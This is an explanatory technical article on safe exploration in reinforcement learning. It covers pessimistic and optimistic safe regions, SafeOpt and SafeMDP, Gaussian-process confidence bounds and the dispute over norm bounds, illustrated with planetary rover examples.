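# Pessimistic and optimistic safe regions in reinforcement learning

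## Exploring when the dangerous states are not known in advance

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the results of its actions. Safe exploration is the problem of learning this way when some results are permanent and the agent does not know beforehand which actions lead to them. The usual example is a planetary rover that has to find out which slopes it can climb without trying one that wrecks or traps it. One family of methods keeps track of two regions. The pessimistic region contains the states that measurements already show to be safe, with a safe way back. The optimistic region contains the states that could still turn out to be safe. The rover drives only in the pessimistic region and uses the optimistic one to decide what to learn next.

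A real rover, Spirit, got trapped on Mars in April 2009 when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. NASA's *Mission News* (2010) records the months of attempts to free it. On one December day the wheels turned far enough to drive 10 metres, but Spirit moved about 2 millimetres forward and 4 millimetres down. The following month NASA declared it a stationary science platform.

Nobody can steer a rover around such spots live from Earth, because the signal takes too long. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human planners have sketched routes from images and terrain data for 28 years, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025 an AI model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, of 210 and 246 metres, from orbital images and slope data, and engineers checked the commands on a virtual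 replica before sending them. Both methods require judging what is safe before the drive. But Wachi and Sui (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that rovers often first encounter hazards on the spot. A fully autonomous rover would have to judge what is safe as it drove.

### The problem in symbols

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. A state s is the agent's situation, here the rover's position on a grid. An action a is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving one square north. The transition function gives the next state for each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state if the outcome is random. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

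Each state also has a reward, such as the scientific value of a rock. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Wachi and Sui add a safety function g and a threshold h. The agent does not know g in advance. It must nonetheless satisfy

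g(s) ≥ h

in the state it occupies at every time step, including all the steps it spends learning. A problem of this kind, with a reward to maximise and a safety limit to respect, is a constrained Markov decision process. The reward still matters, since a rover that never moves from a safe spot satisfies the limit forever and discovers nothing.

The function g might measure wheel slip, for example. *Risk-aware Path Planning via Probabilistic Fusion of Traversability Prediction for Planetary Rovers* (2023) defines the slip ratio of a driving rover as the shortfall in speed divided by the commanded speed, so that 0 is perfect grip and 1 is complete entrapment. By this definition, Spirit's slip ratio in its December attempt was 0.9998. If g(s) is one minus the slip ratio, it is the share of the commanded speed that the rover achieves at s, and the safety rule forbids places where that share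 falls below h.

### Why trial and error fails

Most exploration algorithms push the agent towards whatever it has tried least. Their guarantees typically limit regret, the gap between the reward the agent collects and what a reference policy would have collected. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that this approach assumes the agent can recover from any error. Under that assumption, a single action can lose only a bounded amount of reward, so the agent can try everything and make up the loss later.

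This property is called ergodicity. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a decision process ergodic if any state can be reached from any other by following a suitable policy. They complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly. Once it has crashed, no sequence of commands can get it back into the air, and the algorithm's guarantee of long-run performance no longer applies.

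Reckless exploration does not even speed up learning in such an environment. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation on Martian terrain, an explorer with no safety constraint soon drove into a crater and got stuck, and it learned less about the map than one that had to remain able to return to its starting point.

Even a cleverer algorithm could not avoid the trap without outside knowledge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an environment with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart until it has tried one, and by then it cannot switch. Some theoretical work gets around this by grading the agent only on how well it does from the state it has reached. An agent in Hell then scores perfectly, since all its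 remaining actions are equally bad.

The sound solutions all give the agent extra help or information. An experimenter can reset the agent after each mistake, which works in a simulator but rarely for a rover on Mars. A mentor can take over in unfamiliar states, as Plaut and colleagues propose. Or the agent can start with some prior knowledge. Methods with two regions take this last approach, and the knowledge they require is fairly modest. They need somewhere safe to start and some assurance that g does not change too abruptly.

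### A safe place to start and a smooth safety function

Exploration starts from the safe seed, S_0, a small set of states known to be safe before learning begins. Without it, the agent has no good reason to think any first move is safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) calls the task without any assumptions "clearly a hopeless" one, because the agent would not know where to begin exploring. The seed can be a single safe state, provided the agent can stay there.

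For the agent to explore safely beyond the seed, the values of g at neighbouring states must also be related in some regular way. If g could take any value in the next square, the agent could learn nothing about that square from measurements in the seed and would have to enter it to learn its value.

The simplest version is a Lipschitz constant L, the most that g can change per unit of distance between two states. If the agent visits a point and learns that g is at least 0.58 there, and L is 2 per metre, then g cannot fall below zero within 0.29 metres of that point. With a safety threshold of h = 0, the agent then knows that the whole surrounding disc is safe after visiting only its centre.

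A Gaussian process is a richer way to express the same intuition. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values of g at two states are more strongly correlated the closer the states are. A formula called the kernel sets how fast the correlation fades with distance. Given some noisy measurements, the model produces a best guess of g for every state and a standard deviation for how wrong that guess may be.

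This example uses the kernel settings from *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026), which models terrain strength and wheel slip. The length scale, the distance over which the correlation fades, is 0.6 metres. The standard deviation is 0.5 before any measurement, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The safety function is invented, with an average of zero and a threshold of h = 0, and the rover takes one measurement and gets 0.6. The table shows the resulting predictions, with a range of two standard deviations on either side of the best guess.

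| Distance from the measurement | Best guess of g | Standard deviation | Plausible range of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| 0.3 m | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 1.00 |
| 0.6 m | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.43 to 1.16 |
| 1.2 m | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.91 to 1.07 |

At 0.3 metres, even the low end of the range is above the threshold, so the rover may go there. At 0.6 metres, the best guess is still comfortably positive, but the low end is below the threshold, so the rover must stay away. The spot could still be safe, because the high end is 1.16. The ends of the range are called confidence bounds, written l_t(s) and u_t(s) after t measurements. The agent uses the lower bound to decide where it may go and the upper bound to decide which places might still turn out to be safe. The choice of two standard deviations was arbitrary here, and a real guarantee requires calculating how wide the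 range must be.

Both methods depend on numbers that a person supplies. If the true g changes faster than L or the kernel allows, the calculation still produces a certificate, but the certificate is wrong. Spirit's crust seems to fit either assumption poorly, because such ground bears a rover's weight right up to the point where it gives way.

### SafeOpt: certifying one choice at a time

Sui and colleagues combined these ingredients in SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems where the agent repeatedly picks an option from a fixed list and gets a noisy score for it. The agent must never pick an option whose true score is below h. The same function measures both reward and safety. They designed SafeOpt with electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after injury in mind, where some electrode settings help and others hurt.

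Each round of SafeOpt has the same few steps. The algorithm first updates the confidence bounds on every option. It then certifies any option x for which some already certified option x′ satisfies

l_t(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. This is the disc argument from above, with the lower confidence bound in place of the unknown true value. Among the certified options it looks for expanders, meaning options whose measurement could certify something new if the result came out as high as u_t allows. It also looks for options that could still be the best of the certified ones. Finally it tries whichever option in these two groups has the widest confidence interval.

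Sui and colleagues proved that, under the smoothness assumptions and with suitably wide intervals, every option SafeOpt tries is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, it finds an option within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one it can safely reach, after a finite number of rounds. SafeOpt certifies options outward from the seed in small steps, so it never reaches a much better option that lies beyond a wide band of unsafe ones. No other algorithm that requires certainty and has the same information can reach that option either.

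The experiments compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard method that always picks the option with the highest upper bound and ignores safety. In a test on film ratings, the safety threshold was the average rating, and both methods started from *Return of the Jedi*, a film one user was known to like. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, but GP-UCB's fourth fell below it. Data from 351 spinal stimulations in rats showed the same pattern, with GP-UCB exceeding the safety limit rather quickly.

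A third method chose greedily, always taking the certified option with the highest upper bound. On artificial functions it sometimes got stuck because it did not test mediocre options at the edge of the certified set, which would have allowed the set to grow. This is the reason to seek out expanders deliberately. On the film and rat data, however, the greedy method did nearly as well as SafeOpt, so the size of the advantage seems to depend a good deal on the problem.

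### What changes when the agent has to move

Recommending one film does not restrict which film comes next, but a rover has to drive through everything between its current position and the next place it measures, and then drive on. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to this setting. The threshold test is not enough here, because a patch of flat ground may be safe to stand on but reachable only by crossing a cliff or, worse, easy to enter and impossible to leave.

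Their test on real Martian elevation data contains a trap of the second sort. The simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and one corner of the map has a crater that it can drive into but not out of. Safety depends on the move rather than the place, because a slope that is safe to descend can be too steep to climb. Turchetta and colleagues ran a version of their algorithm that respected the slope limit but did not check for a way back. The rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target, and its exploration ended there. Another version checked for a way back but ignored the slope limit. It modeled the terrain as flat, so it treated every state as escapable, and the rover crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

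The pessimistic region therefore has stricter entry conditions than SafeOpt's certified set. A state must pass the threshold test, be reachable in one step from the agent's current region, and be returnable, meaning it has a path back through certified states only.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on this subject use different definitions of safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing the constraint and separately discusses the ability to return. Three requirements matter most for the methods that follow.

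The strictest requirement is that the agent keep g(s) ≥ h at every step. Some formulations require this with certainty, but an agent that learns g from noisy measurements cannot guarantee that, so SafeOpt and its extension by Turchetta and colleagues require only that the probability of any violation during the run be at most δ.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that an agent recalled at an unannounced moment be able to return home with at least a chosen probability p. Their condition needs no threshold on g, and a crash counts against the agent because it prevents the return. The condition also allows for uncertain transitions.

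The most popular requirement in practice is safety on average. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and caps the expected total cost of a run. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this approach to mathematical convenience, since expected total cost has the same form as expected total reward and similar algorithms can handle it. The amount of protection depends on the cap. Suppose the cost is the number of steps in unsafe states, without discounting. The probability of ever entering one is then at most the expected number of such steps, so a cap of 0.1 keeps the chance of any violation in a run at or below 10%. With a cap of 25, an agent can enter unsafe states in every run and still meet the requirement.

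## How much risk "high probability" leaves

SafeOpt and its extension to moving agents limit the probability of a safety violation over the whole run to at most δ. This guarantee relies on every state's confidence interval containing the true g(s) throughout the run. If an interval is too narrow, the agent can classify an unsafe state as safe and enter it. The remaining risk therefore depends on how wide the designer made the intervals and what assumptions about g that width was based on.

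### From measurements to an interval

A Gaussian process with a prior average of zero turns t measurements into a best guess μ_t(s) and a variance σ_t²(s) for every state s:

μ_t(s) = k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(s) = k(s, s) − k_t(s)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(s)

The kernel k(s, s′) is the model's assumed covariance between g(s) and g(s′). The vector k_t(s) lists the covariances between s and each measured state, the matrix K_t holds those among the measured states, y_t lists the readings, λ is the assumed noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The best guess is a weighted sum of the readings, and the variance is the prior variance minus the reduction from the measurements.

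With one measurement, the matrices become single numbers. In the earlier example, the rover measures 0.6, k(s, s) is 0.25, λ is 0.0001 and the covariance at a distance of 0.6 metres is 0.152. The best guess at that distance is 0.152 × 0.6 / 0.2501 = 0.36. The variance is 0.25 − 0.152² / 0.2501 = 0.158, so the standard deviation is 0.40, as in the table.

The readings y_t affect the best guess but not the variance, so a surprising reading shifts the interval without widening it. With a fixed kernel, the interval widths therefore don't show when g is rougher than the kernel allows.

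The interval itself is

Q_t(s) = [μ_{t−1}(s) − β_t σ_{t−1}(s), μ_{t−1}(s) + β_t σ_{t−1}(s)],

where the width factor β_t is the number of standard deviations on either side. It was 2 in the rover example.

### Certificates that do not expire

A low reading can pull the best guess down and take the lower bound of a certified state below h. The state would then lose its certificate, perhaps while the agent was standing in it or relying on it for the way back. Turchetta and colleagues prevent this in their algorithm, SafeMDP, by intersecting each new interval with all the earlier ones:

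C_t(s) = C_{t−1}(s) ∩ Q_t(s)

The intervals C_t(s) start as C_0(s) = [h, ∞) for states in the safe seed and as the whole real line for all other states. Each step intersects the previous interval with Q_t(s). The bounds l_t(s) and u_t(s) are the ends of C_t(s), so l_t never falls, u_t never rises, and the certified set never shrinks. If every Q_t(s) contains the true value, so does the intersection, and the tighter bounds add no risk of error.

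The drawback is that one wrong interval can leave an unsafe state certified as safe for the rest of the run. Suppose h = 0, the true g(s) is −0.1, and an unlucky early interval runs from 0.05 to 0.60. Later measurements may narrow Q_t(s) to between −0.12 and −0.08, but l_t(s) stays at 0.05, so the state stays certified. The intersection is now empty, so at least one interval must have missed the true value, but SafeMDP does not check for this.

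### The width that theory requires

The usual source for β_t is a theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(s) − μ_{t−1}(s)| ≤ β_t σ_{t−1}(s) for all states s and all t ≥ 1, with

β_t = B + R √(2(Γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

In this theorem, g is a fixed unknown function, and the probability refers only to the measurement noise. The Gaussian process is used for calculation, and g need not be a random draw from it.

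B is an upper bound on the norm of g, which measures how large and how rough g is relative to the kernel. Each kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made up of sums of kernel-shaped bumps and their limits. If k(s, s) = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. With the squared exponential kernel, the bell-shaped one used in the rover example, a function that falls from +1 to −1 has a norm of at least 1.4 if it falls over three length scales, and at least 4.1 if it falls over half a length scale. Bumps in different parts of the map also add to the norm. A function with a hundred bumps of height 1, far apart, has a norm of 10, although it is no steeper than a function with one such bump.

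The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that always stays between −R and R qualifies.

Γ_{t−1} is the maximum information gain, the most information about g that any t − 1 measurements could provide under the model. The agent chooses each measurement based on earlier noisy ones, and the bound has to hold whatever it chooses. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, Γ_t grows no faster than about (ln t)^(d+1). For the rougher Matérn kernels, the known bound on Γ_t is a power of t, so an agent that assumes less smoothness needs wider intervals.

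The proof splits the error of the best guess into two parts. The first, which is at most B times σ, would remain even if the readings were exact, because the model shrinks its guess towards zero and has to fill the gaps between measurements. The second comes from the noise and produces the square root. Chowdhury and Gopalan bound this part for all t at once with a new inequality for accumulated noise.

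With the invented values B = 1, R = 0.1, Γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β_t is 1.53. Cutting the failure probability δ fifty-fold, to 0.001, raises β_t only to 1.60, while doubling B raises it to 2.53. A mistake about the norm can therefore affect β_t much more than choosing a very small δ. These values of β_t look modest partly because the theorem sets λ slightly above 1 regardless of the actual noise, so σ shrinks more slowly than it did in the rover example.

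The information gain is awkward to compute. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version that depends only on the states the agent has actually measured. After t measurements the factor, which now multiplies σ_t(s), is

B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

A program can evaluate this directly, provided that someone supplies B and R.

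### A misplaced square root

Before copying β_t from a paper on safe exploration, it helps to check whether β_t or its square root multiplies σ. SafeMDP uses an older formula, for which the square root is correct. GoOSE (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*) and SNO-MDP (Wachi and Sui) both rely on the 2017 theorem, but their formulas do not match it. The table applies each formula as written to the same invented numbers.

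| Source of the formula | Definition of β_t | Half-width as written | Multiple of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | β_t = B + R√(2(Γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))) | β_t σ | 1.53 |
| SafeMDP | β_t = 2B + 300 Γ_t ln³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm | √β_t σ | about 1,150 at t = 100 |
| GoOSE | √β_t = B + 4R√(Γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)) | β_t σ | 6.2 |
| SNO-MDP | β_t = B + R√(2(Γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))) | √β_t σ | 1.24 |

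GoOSE squares a factor that should not be squared. When the factor is above 1, as here, the error is harmless because it only makes the intervals wider than necessary. SNO-MDP takes an extra square root, which in this example makes the intervals about a fifth too narrow, so the theorem no longer applies to them. The first row gives the correct form, in which B bounds the norm itself and there is no root over β_t.

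The SafeMDP figure is not strictly comparable, because σ is smaller in the older theorem, which uses the real noise level to compute it. Even so, the figure is too large to use in practice, because a rover with such wide intervals would hardly ever certify a new square.

### Safe at each step or safe throughout

In their experiments, all three papers replace the formula for β_t with a constant. SafeMDP sets β_t = 2 and multiplies the standard deviation by its square root, so the confidence interval extends 1.41 standard deviations on each side of the mean. GoOSE sets β_t = 3 and multiplies by β_t itself, so its interval extends three. Wachi and Sui's synthetic test uses 2 for safety and takes the square root, which again gives 1.41.

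The theorems cover the whole run, but Turchetta and colleagues write that they set their constant for safety "per iteration rather than jointly over all the iterations". They explain that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent very cautious, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up part of a fixed total probability of failure.

A per-step guarantee limits the risk at each step, but the risk still accumulates over a run. If each step independently carries a 1% chance of a violation, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.01%.

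The constants are easy to convert into risk if we assume that the error follows the normal distribution the model predicts and that a certified state is exactly borderline. The lower bound of such a state equals h, so the state is unsafe whenever its true value lies below the interval.

| Half-width | Chance that one borderline state is unsafe | Chance of at least one unsafe state among 20 |
|---|---|---|
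| 1.41 standard deviations | 7.9% | 80% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 37% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.14% | 2.7% |

The last column is only an illustration, because it treats the 20 errors as independent. Neighbouring states share the same measurements, so real errors tend to cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows. Most certified states are also well inside the limit, which lowers the risk further. But if g is rougher than the kernel assumes, even the middle column is too optimistic. SafeMDP's rover explored its Martian map without a violation at 1.41 standard deviations, but one map is weak evidence about the failure rate.

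Fiedler and colleagues measured how often SafeOpt fails when the width is a constant number of standard deviations. They built an artificial function with a squared exponential kernel and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times from random safe starting points. They used a width of two standard deviations, which is wider than SafeMDP's. The algorithm tried at least one unsafe option in 2,862 of the runs. When they used the computable formula with the true norm and δ = 0.01, it tried no unsafe options in any of the 10,000 runs.

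The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of function. Fiedler and colleagues gave their test functions a norm of 10, so a valid width factor is above 10, and a factor of 2 was far too small. A factor of 2 works better for some other functions. In a related test with 100 random functions and 10,000 data sets for each, the two-standard-deviation interval failed to contain the function on an average of 2,727 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely, and a designer who does not know g cannot tell whether its failure rate is high or low.

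### The dispute over the norm bound

The correct formula is useful only to someone who knows B, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that in realistic cases nobody does. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, for example as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but none of these lets an engineer derive a numerical upper limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. Several give only lower limits, and some require exact values of the function the agent is still learning. Engineers cannot find B by trial and error either, because the safety requirement applies from the first step.

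If the guessed norm is too low, the guarantee can fail even when the formula is right. Fiedler and colleagues repeated their experiment with an assumed norm of 2.5, and 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 allows only about 100. A very high guess avoids this but can make the intervals so wide that the agent never certifies anything new. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a numerical norm bound. Newer algorithms still assume such a bound, including the one in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025).

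Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. It assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds. After a reading y at state s′, it certifies every state s for which

y − E − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

This is SafeOpt's test with the lower confidence bound replaced by y − E, the lowest value of g(s′) consistent with the reading. If both assumptions hold, the agent never violates the limit, so the guarantee has no δ. The agent still uses the Gaussian process to choose where to measure next, and the designer can tune β_t freely because it no longer affects safety. LoSBO explored well in the experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always explores as far as it could. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so any choice of E leaves some risk when the noise is normal.

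But L is unknown too. The GoOSE paper says that a Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate in practice, and its experiments certify states from the confidence intervals alone. Fiedler and colleagues concede that estimating L from data doesn't solve the problem, because the measurements used for the estimate would already have to be safe. They argue that an engineer can judge a limit on the rate of change, whereas nobody has an intuition for the norm. That seems right for something like the steepness of terrain, but less so for how a robot's performance responds to a controller setting. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) also requires L instead of a norm bound, and builds its intervals from weighted averages of nearby measurements.

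*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm but estimates it during the run. In each round, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and computes their norms. It discards the largest norms (nearly 80 at the paper's settings) and uses the next largest as B. A second estimate, from a neural network, can raise B but never lower it. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured points, because the function often changes most sharply in unsafe areas that the agent will never enter.

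With 99% confidence, which allows for bad luck in drawing the random functions, the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The factor of 0.9 is the chance that the estimated norm is high enough. This formal guarantee is a good deal weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt gives when the norm bound B is known.

In tests, the method did better than that minimum. It underestimated the norm for two of 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. On a function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt was too cautious to find the optimum in the time allowed with a guess of 25, and made unsafe choices with a guess of 1. The new algorithm found the optimum safely. It also stayed safe while improving the controllers of six simulated machines and in 30 trials on a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum balanced on a rotating arm.

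The weak point is the assumption that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true distribution and that their random functions amount to a prior belief about g. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, much like those the algorithm generates, so the two failures in 200 are little evidence of how often it would fail on other kinds of functions.

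A second method, from *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), uses neither the norm nor L. Instead, the designer supplies a procedure that generates plausible functions. The algorithm draws many functions from this procedure and adjusts each to fit the data, allowing for noise. At every point, the lowest value among them becomes the lower bound and the highest the upper bound. A formula gives the number of functions needed, which grows with the number of options. For one unknown function over 1,000 options, the algorithm must draw more than 20,000 functions per round for the bounds to have a 90% chance of containing the true function. The paper also offers a variant that may give tighter bounds.

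They tuned a real Furuta pendulum over 20 rounds without a violation. However, their theorem covers each round separately, so the risks add up. At 99% per round, it allows up to a 20% chance of at least one violation over 20 rounds. The theorem also holds only if the true function behaves like a draw from the recipe.

The recipe can build its sampled functions from Haar wavelets, which are step-shaped, so the functions can have jumps that a smooth kernel rules out. In principle, it could then represent ground like the crust that trapped Spirit. Before the rover had encountered such a jump, though, the designer would still have to decide how common and how large the jumps are.

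## How the two regions are computed from the same measurements

After each measurement the agent has a lower bound l_t(s) and an upper bound u_t(s) on the safety function at every state. It puts both through the same test, which asks whether the value at one state is high enough to vouch for a state nearby. A state s belongs to the pessimistic constraint set if some state s′ in the current pessimistic region satisfies

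l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

It belongs to the optimistic constraint set if some state s′ in the current optimistic region satisfies

u_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

SafeOpt uses the pessimistic test, and the optimistic test differs only in which bound it uses. To turn a constraint set into a region, the algorithm also removes states that the agent cannot reach or could not return from.

The distance d can be measured in metres or grid squares, but some papers derive it from the kernel as √(k(s, s) − 2k(s, s′) + k(s′, s′)). The norm bound B is then also the Lipschitz constant, so the theory needs one number instead of two. Turchetta and colleagues do this in the theory of GoOSE, as do Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*. That paper also reverses the sign, so high values are dangerous and the upper bound determines where the agent may go. Setting g to minus the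 paper's function gives the form used here.

### Why every certified state is safe

The width factor is meant to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value of g. If every interval does, the pessimistic region contains only safe states. Turchetta and colleagues proved this for SafeMDP by induction, and Murali and colleagues give a slightly fuller version of the proof.

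At the start, the region is the safe seed S_0, which is safe by assumption. Now suppose that every state in the region was safe after t − 1 measurements. Any state s that joins at the next update must have passed the pessimistic test through some s′ already in the region, so

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the definition of L, the second holds because the interval at s′ is correct, and the third is the test. The new state is therefore safe, and the old ones remain safe because g does not change. Since the agent moves only within the region, it never enters an unsafe state.

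The chain of inequalities requires a correct interval at s′ but does not use the fact that s′ is safe. Errors therefore do not accumulate as the region grows, and the same δ covers every certified state. The safety of s′ still matters in practice, because the agent may have to go there to measure it.

The harm from an error in L is also limited. If g can change by 0.7 per square but the designer assumed 0.5, a state certified from one square away can be up to 0.2 below the threshold.

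The proof fails if u_t replaces l_t, because the true value at s′ may well be lower than its upper bound, so the agent may enter only the pessimistic region. It can plan a route through a state that is only in the optimistic region, but it must certify that state as safe before entering it.

### Four cells in a line

This example has four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3, with h = 0 and L = 0.5 per cell. The agent starts in cell 0, where measurements have narrowed the interval to [0.8, 1.4]. The table shows both tests applied from cell 0.

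| Cell | Pessimistic test: 0.8 − 0.5d | Optimistic test: 1.4 − 0.5d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Certified |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Certified |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Only optimistic |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | Not certifiable from cell 0 |

The agent may drive to cell 1 but not to cell 2, so to reach cell 2 it should first measure at cell 1. Suppose the interval at cell 1 then becomes [0.7, 1.1]. Cell 2 now passes the pessimistic test, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the agent may enter it. Cell 3 is two cells from cell 1, so its pessimistic value is −0.3 and its optimistic value is 0.1, which makes it a candidate. A lower bound of at least 0.5 at cell 2 would certify cell 3.

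A bad result at cell 1 would also have been informative. If the interval had been [0.3, 0.4], even the best plausible value at cell 1 would have been too low to certify cell 2, since 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. But cell 2 would still have passed the optimistic test through cell 0, where the upper bound is 1.4.

If g is at most 0.4 at cell 1, it can be at most 0.9 at cell 0, which is not enough to certify cell 2 either. The formulas do not use the upper bound at cell 1 to lower the one at cell 0. A Gaussian process lowers the bound at cell 0 somewhat, but the optimistic set can still include states that the agent already has enough information to rule out. This takes extra time but does not affect safety.

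### Certifiable is not the same as possibly safe

The −0.1 for cell 3 in the table is the lowest value g could have there if its value at cell 0 were 1.4, not an upper bound on g. The highest possible value at cell 3 in that case is 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9, so the cell may be safe. However, the agent cannot certify cell 3 as safe from cell 0, however favorable the measurements there are.

The optimistic set therefore contains the states that the agent could certify if the best plausible values held. This is close to how Turchetta and colleagues describe it in the GoOSE paper. Wachi and Sui describe it more loosely, as all states that "may be safe with even a small probability". They also say that states outside the set are unsafe with high probability, and Murali and colleagues say much the same, but this does not follow from their formulas. For example, cell 3 fails the optimistic test from cell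 0 even though there is no evidence that it is unsafe.

The looser description does fit a simpler definition, which compares each state's own interval with the threshold. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) calls a state pessimistically safe if l_t(s) ≥ h and optimistically safe if u_t(s) ≥ h. If the intervals are correct, a state outside this optimistic set is unsafe, because even its highest plausible value is below the threshold. The safety proof also reduces to g(s) ≥ l_t(s) ≥ h, with no Lipschitz constant.

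Each test can certify states that the other rejects. In the earlier rover example, the spot 0.3 metres from the measurement had a lower bound of 0.06 under the model, so it passes on its own interval. With L = 2 per metre, the Lipschitz test gives 0.58 − 0.60 = −0.02, so the spot just fails. A state whose interval is very wide can easily fail on that interval but pass the Lipschitz test. An agent can use both tests and certify a state that passes either, provided that both sets of assumptions hold. Prajapat and colleagues start from the intervals and offer the Lipschitz bound as a way to enlarge the pessimistic set. The SafeMDP experiments certified states from the intervals alone and used L only to choose where to measure.

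Under the simpler definition, with normally distributed errors and an interval of two standard deviations each way, the pessimistic set contains the states with at least a 97.7% chance of being safe, and the optimistic set contains those with at least a 2.3% chance. The optimistic set therefore includes states that are very unlikely to be safe as well as states that probably are, such as the forbidden spot at 0.6 metres in the rover example, which has about an 82% chance of being safe.

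Wachi and Sui calculate this probability in one variant of their algorithm so that the agent's plans better account for states whose safety is uncertain. They don't use it to decide where the agent may go.

### Safe, unsafe and uncertain

Two years before SNO-MDP, Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, had sorted the states into three classes instead. The safe class is the pessimistic region. A state s is unsafe if some state s′ anywhere on the map satisfies

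u_t(s′) + L · d(s, s′) ≤ h,

which means that even the highest plausible value at s′, plus the largest possible rise on the way, does not get above the threshold. Everything else is uncertain.

In the example with four cells, cells 2 and 3 are both uncertain. Cell 3 has a value of 2.9, and it would count as unsafe only at 0 or less. The three classes therefore distinguish between cells that are "not certifiable from here" and cells that are "shown to be unsafe", which the optimistic set in SNO-MDP combines.

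An agent has difficulty showing that a state is unsafe. The inequality can hold only if u_t(s′) is no higher than h, so the agent needs evidence about a state at or below the threshold, and a careful agent never visits one. It needs either a model that extrapolates from safe states or a sensor that works at a distance. In Wachi and Sui's synthetic test, for instance, the agent could observe the neighbouring squares as well as its own. If an agent in cell 1 observed cell 2 and got an upper bound of −0.1, it would classify cell 2 as unsafe. Cell 3 would stay uncertain, because −0.1 + 0.5 is above zero.

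Wachi and colleagues also class a state as unsafe if it passes the pessimistic test but has no certified way back. If the only route back passes through an uncertain square, certifying that square later moves the state into the safe class. The name "unsafe" is a bit unfortunate, since it covers both states known to be bad and states the agent can't get out of yet.

The classes give the agent two versions of the world to plan in, one that treats uncertain states as safe and one that treats them as unsafe. The agent ranks its options by a weighted average of their scores in the two versions, using a weight η between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At η = 1, only the optimistic version counts, but the agent must still choose its next state from the safe class. Changing η therefore affects what the agent aims for without expanding the set of states it may enter.

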